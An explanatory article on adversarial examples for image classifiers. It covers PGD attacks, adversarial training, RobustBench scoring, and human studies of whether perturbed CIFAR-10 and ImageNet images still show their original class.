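# Do adversarial images that also fool people count as valid attacks? How human studies check the labels of perturbed images

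## Adversarial images and the label they are supposed to keep

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a computer program gives the wrong answer about what it shows. There were already more than 3,000 papers on the subject when Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote *RobustBench* (2020). Many of them report the percentage of attacks that succeed, which assumes that an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. This assumption is hard to doubt when the alterations are very small. Researchers who show the altered pictures to people have found that it sometimes fails, even on a standard benchmark.

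Adversarial images target image classifiers. A classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each class on a fixed list, then outputs the class with the highest score. Modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the labels of a large set of images. Researchers then use a separate set of test images to measure how well the network classifies images outside the training set. A test image that hasn't been altered is called the clean image, and the class the dataset assigns to it is the original label.

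Three datasets come up again and again in this work.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Image size in pixels | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, in grey | 10 | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, in colour | 10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds of object, in colour | 1,000 | Varies; networks often take a 224 × 224 crop | 150,528 for that crop |

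MNIST is the oldest and easiest of these image datasets. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) lists 60,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. CIFAR-10 also has 10,000 test images, exactly 1,000 for each of its ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*): airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. At this size an animal's head may be only a few pixels across, so people sometimes have to guess what even the clean image shows.

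### How large a change the attacker may make

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each number in the image, which the attacker adds to the clean image. The literature mostly uses two norms to measure its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images, treating each as a point with 3,072 coordinates. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. Croce and colleagues set ε at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet.

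The budget is written as a fraction of 255 because computers store the red, green and blue in each pixel as whole numbers from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (all of it), which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attack raise or lower each value by up to eight levels. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 90 and blue at 60, the attack can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 82 to 98 and blue from 52 to 68. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, the bottom of the scale.

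A change of eight levels is a slight shift of shade in a single pixel. But the ℓ∞ norm does not limit how many pixels change, so an attacker can shift all 3,072 values by eight levels at once, in any pattern. A faint contour can then fade in one place while another appears elsewhere. A perturbation of this size has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same dataset. The ℓ2 budget instead allows a change of roughly 2.3 levels in every value, or of half the whole scale in a single value. Neither norm takes into account what the image shows.

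### How an attack finds the perturbation, and how training uses it

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basic method. It needs full access to the network and a loss, meaning a number that is high when the network gives the original label a low score. Calculus then yields, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack moves every value one step in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

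$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the clean image, xᵗ the image after t steps, y the original label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ gives the directions, and sgn keeps only their signs, so every value moves by the same step size α. S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and Π pulls the image back within that budget, which in the ℓ∞ case means clipping each value to its permitted range.

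For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Suppose the red value starts at its clean setting of 120 and the sign stays positive. The first four steps raise it to 128. The fifth would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. In practice, they started from a random point within the budget. The label y is a fixed input to the formula. The attack pushes the network's answer away from y, and no term in the formula depends on whether a person would still choose y.

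Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, uses the same procedure. Each round runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a minimum over a maximum, in which the attack maximizes the loss over perturbations and training adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum. The result is called a robust network, while a standard network is trained only on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack.

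This kind of robustness requires more computation in training and lowers accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues calculated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a round of training with ten attack steps takes about nine times the computation of an ordinary round. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared published robust networks with standard ones of the same or a closely related design and found that, on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower.

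Adversarial training also relies on the original label, because it trains the network to assign the perturbed image to class y. If the attack has turned the picture into something else, the network is trained on a wrong label.

### From attacks to a leaderboard

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still assigns to the original label under attack. Ideally, it would be measured against every perturbation within the budget, but checking them all is computationally infeasible for all but small networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still assigns to the original label. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may change the model's label for more images, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

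*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated robustness scores to the way people ran PGD, particularly its fixed step size and usual loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, the gradient came out as zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD had nothing to follow. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's answers.

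Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, each with a different loss. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth queries the network repeatedly and uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images the earlier ones failed to break. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% for 13 of them.

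The guide that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software includes an example small enough to follow by hand. It runs only the first two attacks against a robust network, using 50 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Stage | Images still given the original label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| After the first attack, which breaks 19 | 27 of 50 | 54% |
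| After the second attack, which breaks 1 more | 26 of 50 | 52% |

The last line is the robust accuracy. The four images that the network got wrong before any attack count against it as well.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies the full AutoAttack to submitted models under fixed perturbation budgets. If someone has found a stronger attack on a model, RobustBench ranks that model by the lower score. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls RobustBench the reference benchmark and AutoAttack its current standard tool. On the CIFAR-10 table for the 8/255 budget, a standard network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy. The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

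### What the score takes for granted

Under this scoring rule, the top network gets about one test image in four wrong. The software counts an error whenever the network's answer on a perturbed image differs from the stored original label, and no person looks at the perturbed images. So the score measures the network's mistakes only if the original label is still correct for each image after the attack.

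The people who built these tests acknowledged this in writing. Croce and colleagues explain that they take their budgets from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state the assumption formally, using O for a labelling oracle, an idealised source of an image's true label that a group of people can stand in for. The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that O(x\*) = O(x) for every perturbed image x\* within the budget around the original image x.

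The assumption that a perturbed image keeps its label fails when the perturbation budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Neither a person nor a classifier can name the digit or animal in a grey square, yet the usual scoring would count every wrong guess as a failure. They also thought that an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 on MNIST digits allowed changes large enough to confuse even a human. A budget of 8/255 is far smaller than either, but the same limit applies to all 10,000 test images, whether the animal fills the frame and stands out sharply or is brown and blurry against brown grass. People therefore have to look at the perturbed images to find out whether every label still holds.

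One example from Bartoldson and colleagues' small human study of CIFAR-10 is a clean test image labeled "horse". They ran AutoAttack on it at the usual 8/255 budget, against their own leading network, and people who saw the result no longer agreed that it was a horse. They count it among the images that clearly depict a wrong class, which is a worse problem than blurriness. Even the weaker ten-step PGD attack used in training produced an image that could pass for either a horse or a dog.

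On the leaderboard, this picture counts as an error, just like a picture that anyone would still call a horse but the network calls something else. A person who answered honestly would also be marked wrong. Counting the errors of this kind first requires a rule for whether a perturbed picture that no longer shows a horse is a valid attack.

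## What should count as a valid attack

The scorer can compare the network's answer with either the label the dataset gave the clean image or the label the altered image now deserves, and whether the altered horse is a valid attack depends on that choice. Researchers usually treat the two labels as interchangeable, and the dispute over validity is about what to do when they differ.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

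Tramèr and colleagues define the labelling oracle, O, as a function that takes any image, including one that no camera would produce, and returns either one of the dataset's classes or the symbol ⊥. They call ⊥ the "garbage class" and use it for images that have no valid label. For CIFAR-10, O would return "frog" for a clear picture of a frog and ⊥ for a uniform grey square. Nobody has such an oracle, so they asked a group of people instead and accepted a label when at least 70% agreed on it.

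Let f(x\*) be the network's answer on an image x\*. By the broadest definition, x\* is an adversarial example if someone made it in order to fool the network and

$$f(x^{*}) \neq O(x^{*})$$

This definition mentions no clean image and no budget, so an attacker could draw x\* from scratch. The usual definition is narrower. It starts from a clean image x that the network classifies correctly, and it requires that

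$$f(x^{*}) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x^{*}-x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The main attraction of this definition is that it needs no oracle. Software can instantly check whether the answer changed and how far the image is from the original, whereas the broad definition needs a new label for every image an attack produces. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) does not use the broad definition because researchers usually have no labels for perturbed images. Researchers still usually compare the network's answer with the clean image's label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does so even while tracing how accuracy falls over a whole range of budgets, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts a network as robust on an image only if the network gives the clean image's class to every image within the budget.

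Suppose the clean image shows a horse and the network's output is "horse". If the altered image still shows a horse, so that O(x\*) = O(x), an answer is wrong exactly when it has changed, and the two definitions agree. If the altered image now shows a dog, the definitions can disagree. A network that switches to "dog" has changed its answer but is right, and one that still outputs "horse" is wrong even though its answer hasn't changed. An output of "frog" is both changed and wrong, so the definitions agree in that case, but only O(x\*) = O(x) guarantees agreement for every output.

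In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) split the usual definition of a successful attack in two. Some papers compare the network's answer on the perturbed image with its answer on the clean image. Others compare it with the clean image's true label, as RobustBench does. Both versions match the broad definition, which counts any perturbed image the network mislabels, if the network was right about the clean image and nearby images always share a true label. They call the second condition "truth proximity". They recommend the broad definition as the default because even a perfect classifier can look fragile under the other two.

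They work this out for a toy problem in which the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the true label is "yes" when ten particular positions all hold a one, and a classifier checks exactly those ten positions. In a random string, about half of them already hold a one, so it takes about five changes to turn a "no" into a "yes". If robustness means the number of changes needed to alter the classifier's answer, its robustness is about five. But the true label changes whenever the answer does, so no number of changes makes the classifier wrong.

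The usual definition can also make a bad classifier look robust. Suppose a classifier checks 100 positions when only ten determine the true label. The formulas of Diochnos and colleagues imply that altering its answer takes about 50 changes on average, while making it wrong takes no more than 11 on average. The attacker sets the ten relevant positions to one, which makes the true label "yes", but the classifier still answers "no" because some of the other positions it checks hold a zero.

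### Who is wrong about a perturbed image

The table below applies this to a test image originally labeled "horse". The answer people give when they have had time to look counts as the true label. Where people see a different class, the example uses "dog".

| What people see | Network answers "horse", the original label | Network answers "dog", people's new label | Network answers something else |
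|---|---|---|---|
| A horse | Nobody erred. The benchmark scores it as correct. | Does not arise, since people have no new label. | The network erred. The benchmark scores an error. |
| A dog | The network erred. The benchmark scores it as correct. | Nobody erred. The benchmark scores an error. | The network erred. The benchmark scores an error. |
| Nothing recognisable | There was no right class to give. The benchmark scores it as correct. | Does not arise, since people have no new label. | There was no right class to give. The benchmark scores an error. |

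The benchmark checks a network's answer only against the image's original label. This is harmless while people still see a horse in an altered picture of a horse. If they now see a dog, the benchmark marks "dog" wrong and "horse" correct. When a network still answers "horse", the image is an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that the true label has changed but the model's answer has not. An answer of "frog" would be a real mistake, and deleting every image whose label changed would remove such mistakes from the results too.

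Taken literally, the broad definition counts any answer an ordinary classifier gives for an unrecognisable image as an error, because the classifier must pick a class and O labels the image ⊥. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring a robust classifier to agree with O only on images to which O assigns a class.

Another option is to let the network decline to answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could submit any image, but they won only if every human judge agreed that it was unambiguously one of the two and the model confidently gave the other. An image that confused or divided the judges therefore could not count against a model. A model could abstain on every attack without penalty, but to enter it had to reach 80% accuracy on a private set of clean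 images, which ruled out models that always abstain. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart in an arbitrary image. Judges are much less likely to agree unanimously on cats and dogs at 32 × 32 pixels.

### Do people's mistakes excuse the network?

Bartoldson and colleagues think that images people also misread should not count against the model. They call an image invalid if it no longer perceptibly shows the class in its label, either because it shows an object of a wrong class (deceptive) or because it shows no object clearly (ambiguous). They argue that a robustness score should measure how close a network has come to human performance. If an attack makes some images of horses look like dogs, a network that saw exactly as people do would lose points on those images, and researchers would keep trying to close a gap that cannot be closed.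 Bartoldson and colleagues want future attacks to produce only valid images, and until then they would remove the invalid ones from the test.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a mistake should not be defined as a departure from human judgement, because human answers would then be correct by definition and nothing could be an adversarial example for people. They give the example of asking whether a number is prime. People in a hurry will often get this wrong, and we would want a model to give the correct answer rather than the popular one. On this view, the altered horse may have fooled both the network and the people, in which case removing it from the benchmark would hide a weakness they share.

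The comparison is imperfect because whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and it is hard to find a fact of that kind about an altered picture. The animal in the original photograph was a horse, but that may not settle the class of the altered picture, which is probably no longer a photograph of any ordinary scene, as Elsayed and colleagues point out. They find it philosophically difficult to say what the real class of such a picture is. In practice they rely on human judgment, counting an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, and they assume that their perturbations are too small to change the true class.

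Their experiment, in which people saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, relies on human judgement in the same way. They chose a perturbation meant to preserve the class for a "no-limit human", someone with as much time as they want. Hurried viewers' answers can therefore count as wrong because unhurried viewers' answers set the correct class. This is a good reason not to excuse a network's mistake just because some person was also fooled. It is a much weaker objection to Bartoldson and colleagues, who note that people may fail to find the correct category for images like theirs even with extra time.

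A better objection to their proposal, based on the table, is that Bartoldson and colleagues showed people only the images that their network had got wrong. They could therefore find answers wrongly marked as errors, but not answers wrongly marked as correct, such as "horse" for a horse picture that now shows a dog. Removing images on this basis can only raise the score. This does not refute the principle, but applying it fairly means also checking the images that the network got "right".

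The assumption behind the budgets also supports the principle, since the score was not meant to cover images that have lost their labels. One can accept the principle even though people make mistakes, because nobody has a better way to find out what a small, altered picture shows.

### How the attacker's goal changes the answer

Both sides of that argument start from what the image shows, whereas Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) start from the person who made it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they argue that most papers on defences study an abstract game not tied to any particular security problem. A real attacker's goal determines what the image has to preserve. The paper distinguishes five levels of freedom an attacker may have in choosing the image.

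| What the attacker may submit | Example | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing case | The whole appearance |
| A given image with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter | The match, in a form that viewers can enjoy |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards look on | Nothing of the attacker's own face, as long as the result looks like a real one |
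| Anything that carries certain content | Spam in the form of an image | The advertisement |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Nothing |

The people watching the stolen boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will tolerate obvious cropping or a wide border. Gilmer and colleagues question an example that many papers cite, in which subtle changes to a stop sign make a self-driving car misread it. They argue that a vandal could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also describe an attacker who submits unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on clean images make this attack easier.

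They tried a content-preserving attack on the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the leading defence for that dataset. The attack changed only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network misclassified all of them. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. A norm limit large enough to allow the background changes would also have let an attacker turn one digit into another. Such a limit can therefore exclude attacks that clearly preserve the label while allowing some that change it.

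Some attackers want people to recognise nothing. Gilmer and colleagues cite work on hidden voice commands, which sound like noise to a listener but which a voice assistant interprets as instructions. The attack is useful because the human answer is ⊥. A general rule that a valid attack must be recognisable to people would exclude it. The rule that Bartoldson and colleagues propose makes sense for tests of object recognition and should apply only to them.

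There is also a good reply to Gilmer and colleagues, which is that much of this research isn't about stopping attackers. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and they list uses for it outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues accept such motives and object only when authors claim to be improving security. They also explain that the budget was originally useful because it saved labelling. If every image close to a labelled horse is also a horse, researchers can test a network on any number of new images without paying anyone to label them. Gilmer and colleagues call this "label propagation". It works only if the new images keep the original label, so research that relies on it depends on the human check even more than security research does.

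Human judges are still needed even when the goal is clear. Gilmer and colleagues concede that no obvious formula can determine whether a change has preserved an image's content. What to ask the judges depends on the goal. For the boxing stream, one would ask whether viewers can still follow the match, and for the disguise, whether the face looks real. For a benchmark such as RobustBench, which tests whether a network can name the object in a picture, the right question is whether people with time to look still give the original label.

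### Keeping the label and going unnoticed

Papers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible and take it for granted that the label has survived. These are separate properties, and Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give each its own condition. Their definition covers attacks that no pixel norm limits, such as recolouring a wall in the background. It starts from a clean image x with exactly one correct label, which the network f gives correctly. Let H(x) be the label that people most often give x, and R_H(x) a person's rating of how modified x looks. The altered image x\* has to meet three conditions:

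- **Semantic preservation.** People's commonest label is the same for both images: $H(x^{*}) = H(x)$.
- **Attack success.** The network's answer differs from that label: $f(x^{*}) \neq H(x^{*})$.
- **Δ-imperceptibility.** On average, people rate altered images as about as modified as original ones: $\lvert \mathbb{E}[R_H(x^{*})] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)] \rvert \le \Delta$. In their own analysis Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2.

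An image can keep its label and still look tampered with, like the digit with a line through it. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately used perturbations that people could see but that left a cat looking like a cat. Conversely, if an alteration turned a horse into an ordinary dog, someone who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect an edit, so the image could meet the imperceptibility condition while failing semantic preservation.

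That could not happen if the rater could compare the image with the original, because anyone would notice a horse turning into a dog. Gilmer and colleagues call changes that pass this stricter comparison "indistinguishable" and treat them as content-preserving by definition. So when researchers report that people noticed nothing, we learn little about the label unless those people saw the clean image.

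Semantic preservation and attack success are enough for a valid attack on a classifier. If an attack meets both criteria, the network's answer differs from both the original label and the altered image's correct label, so the attack counts under both the broad definition and the usual one. Diochnos and colleagues describe differing from both labels as a stronger guarantee than differing from either alone. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) defines a separate loss for errors on perturbations that leave the true label unchanged, and shows that it equals the losses for the other definitions when no perturbation changes a true label. Imperceptibility matters only to an attacker who has to avoid suspicion. Elsayed and colleagues add that it cannot be part of the general definition, because a person who has changed their mind about what a picture shows must have perceived a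 difference.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that people call an altered picture a dog after a tenth of a second and a horse after ten seconds. If O stands for people with unlimited time, the label is still "horse", so the attack is valid and a network that says "dog" is wrong, as are the people who answered in a hurry. The definition that Fazlija and colleagues give does not specify a viewing time, so two teams could apply it to the same picture, one with brief glimpses and one without a time limit, and reach opposite verdicts. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a motive to search.

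Suppose that ten people look at a perturbed image for as long as they like. Six say "horse", three say "dog" and one sees nothing recognisable. The most common answer is "horse", so Fazlija and colleagues would count the label as preserved. Under the 70% threshold of Tramèr and colleagues, the image has no agreed label. Brown and colleagues would reject it because the judges were not unanimous. If the network says "dog", the image is a valid attack under the first rule but not under the last. A rule based on the most common answer also misses some of the attack's effect on people. If all ten had said "horse" about the clean image, the perturbation changed four people's answers, but the rule gives the same result as if it had changed none.

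The last case is a picture that people misread before anyone attacked it. The dataset says "horse", but the picture is a brown blur that people call a deer, both before and after the perturbation. The formal definitions exclude this case. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the dataset's label always matches the oracle's. Fazlija and colleagues require a single correct label, and they also exclude images that the network misclassified from the start, since an attacker could submit one unchanged and claim success. Real test sets contain both images that people misread and images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

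For the brown blur, O(x\*) = O(x), so the attack has not changed what people see. But anyone who compares people's answer for the altered picture with the stored label will find a mismatch and blame the attack. The actual cause is a wrong label in the dataset or a picture too small to read. A network that answers "deer" should still not be marked wrong, but a stricter attack would not prevent that error. The only way to distinguish this case from the horse that became a dog is to have people label the clean image as well.

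## Which small changes alter what people see

Paying people to label the clean and perturbed versions of every image is expensive, so it helps to know in advance which attacks are likely to change the label. Two perturbations of the same size can affect people very differently, even though the idea of a perturbation budget depends on size as a guide. Much of the difference comes from which network the attacker used to find the perturbation.

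### Why a budget cannot guarantee the label

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same norm to the original photograph, the goldfinch looked untouched. In a second pair, both changes had a norm of 22, but one turned a hermit crab into a strawberry and the other left the crab looking the same. A rule based on ℓ2 size alone can't make a network change its label for the pineapple and keep it for the noise. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

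Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) describe the opposite problem in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. If someone slightly shifts and rotates a 32 × 32 picture of a dog, people still see the same dog, but nearly every value in the image changes. The ℓ2 norm of the change is at least 15.8, more than 30 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a definition. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if, for any image x, every image with the same label is closer to x than every image with a different label:

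$$O(x_1)=O(x)\neq O(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

A distance that breaks this rule even once is misaligned. Under an aligned distance, a picture of a goldfinch on a snowy branch would be closer to every other picture of a goldfinch than to a picture of the same branch with a pineapple on it. Pixel norms compare images one pixel value at a time, so they put the goldfinch picture closer to the pineapple picture than to other pictures of goldfinches.

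The problem also affects simple images. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, differs by an ℓ2 norm of only 3.21. Shifting all 784 pixel values by about 0.115 gives the same norm, but it only adds a faint haze, and the digit stays readable. The ℓ∞ norm works better for this pair, because at least one pixel differs by 0.996, almost the whole scale. But it doesn't always match human perception either. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain (shower curtains are another ImageNet class), while a random perturbation of the same size means nothing to people.

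Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that finding an aligned distance to replace pixel norms is as hard as solving the whole classification task. Under an aligned distance, an image is always closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class. If we had one for CIFAR-10, we could store one labelled picture for each of the ten classes, give each new picture the label of the nearest stored one, and never make a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't.

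The lemma rules out a perfect distance, but a benchmark can manage with much less. It only needs a budget that is too small to change the label of any test image. Tramèr and colleagues write the size of the smallest perturbation Δ that moves an image x from its class y to another as

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

If the budget is below ε\*(x) for every test image, no perturbation within it can turn any of them into another class, even if the norm is misaligned. But ε\*(x) differs from image to image, and nobody can calculate it without the oracle. The formula also leaves out changes that only make a picture unrecognisable, which may take a smaller perturbation. Deciding whether a particular budget is small enough therefore requires experiments with people.

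### How people respond to changes of the same size

Sharif and colleagues made two attacked versions of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They used PGD attacks on the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (about 25/255). After each attack step, they used an automatic similarity score to make one version look more like the original and the other look less like it. They ran a similar experiment with an ℓ2 norm of 6. Separate groups of people saw the clean images and the two attacked versions, and each person classified 25 images by choosing from ten classes.

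| Images shown | Answers matching the original label, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | Answers matching the original label, ℓ2 of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 93% |
| Attacked, adjusted to look similar | 79% | 89% |
| Attacked, adjusted to look different | 36% | 57% |

The bottom row shows that these budgets allow perturbations that change what people see. It doesn't show that ordinary attacks find such perturbations, because Sharif and colleagues were looking for changes that would mislead people. Their ℓ∞ budget is also about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and their ℓ2 norm is twelve times the usual 0.5. They accept that smaller budgets might not fool anyone. The middle row is more worrying for the ℓ∞ norm, since accuracy fell by 12 points even though the researchers were trying to preserve the picture's appearance. The 4-point drop in the ℓ2 experiment was not statistically significant.

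People were also less confident about the bottom-row images. In the ℓ∞ experiment, average confidence fell from 4.45 out of 5 on clean images to 3.04, which suggests that many of the pictures were ambiguous. Sharif and colleagues got a different result when one of them edited MNIST digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. Only 3% of answers matched the original digit, but average confidence was still 4.19, so these images were deceptive. People were still 97% correct on images from an automatic attack that changed slightly more pixels.

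All these experiments asked what the picture showed, but people can notice a change long before it affects their answer. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured when they first notice. The researchers showed 68 people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each person strengthened a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Four trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and the researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped close to that change in all four.

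In the cat picture, people noticed a shift in 288 red values at a median of 62 levels out of 255 when the values were scattered, but at a median of 37 levels when they were around the eyes. This is evidence against any pixel norm determining what people notice, because every norm rates the two shifts as equally large at the same strength. In the panda picture, people noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels, but needed 9.5 levels to notice a change to the whole picture. The 3-norm, which cubes the differences instead of squaring them, fitted best overall, but only loosely.

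Sen and colleagues used PGD to perturb an image of a macaw so that a standard network was pushed towards the answer "cleaver". People noticed the perturbation at a median ℓ2 norm equivalent to about two levels per pixel value. They could flip back to the original as often as they liked, which makes small changes much easier to spot. They didn't have to name the bird, so the result doesn't directly measure whether the perturbation changed the label they would give.

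### The attacked network matters

Neither of these studies compared perturbations made on different kinds of network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, did, and found a very large difference. ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network, and a robustified one is what is called a robust network here.)

Gaziv and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50, a common network design, and three robust versions trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They ran PGD on each network to perturb 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs at a range of ℓ2 budgets. Some perturbations pushed the network's answer away from the original label, and others pushed it towards a particular wrong class. Because most people don't know ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the study used an existing set of nine broad ones: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab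 and insect.

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online to label the pictures. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200. Nine buttons then appeared in a random arrangement, and people had unlimited time to choose one. A session had 130 trials, 100 of them with pictures that might be perturbed. The other 30 showed unperturbed photographs or plain triangles and circles, and the researchers used the shapes to correct for careless answers.

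| Perturbation, at an ℓ2 budget of 30 | Effect on people's answers |
|---|---|
| Robust network, pushing away from the original class | About 90% no longer named the original class |
| Robust network, pushing towards a chosen class | 60% named the chosen class |
| Standard network, pushing away from the original class | Very little change |
| Standard network, pushing towards a chosen class | No shift towards the chosen class |
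| Blend with a real photograph of the chosen class | No shift towards the chosen class |

Someone guessing among nine buttons would pick the chosen class about 11% of the time. The table's robust-network results are for a network trained with a budget of 3. The network trained with a budget of 1 was less effective. The one trained with a budget of 10 steered people towards a chosen class about as well as the budget-3 network, but needed larger perturbations to move them off the original class. So a larger training budget didn't always produce perturbations that misled people more.

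Gaziv and colleagues chose the limit of 30 because people still recognise objects after random changes of that size. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. Their result therefore resembles the goldfinch example. An important difference for benchmarks is that Tramèr and colleagues chose the pineapple themselves, whereas Gaziv and colleagues used an ordinary attack algorithm, which found the harmful changes without any information about how people would respond.

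The effect also appeared with photographs from outside the original dataset. People named the chosen class 55% of the time when the attack started from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short display probably doesn't explain the result. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and people with unlimited time might recover some of the original labels.

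The likely explanation is that PGD uses whatever changes raise the network's loss fastest. In a standard network, these can be faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to those patterns, so an attack has to change something more substantial, such as the features that make an animal look like a dog.

Work on computer models of the brain fits this explanation. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used brain scans of four people to build models that use a network's internal outputs to predict how strongly parts of a person's visual cortex respond to a picture. The networks were 14 existing ones and several robust versions of ResNet-50. At a small ℓ2 budget of 5, a perturbation found on one standard-network model had little effect on the others. Perturbations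 found on robust-network models carried over better, though they still worked best on the model they came from.

McNeal and Ratan Murty then enlarged each perturbation until it strongly changed the prediction of the model it was made for. With robust networks, perturbations meant to increase the response of a face-selective region made pictures look more like faces, and those aimed at a scene-selective region turned people into parts of the background. With standard networks, the pictures looked the same as before. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the robust-network models needed much larger perturbations to reach the target. Gaziv and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks under the same limit on perturbation size. McNeal and Ratan Murty haven't yet tested their predictions by showing the altered pictures to people in a scanner.

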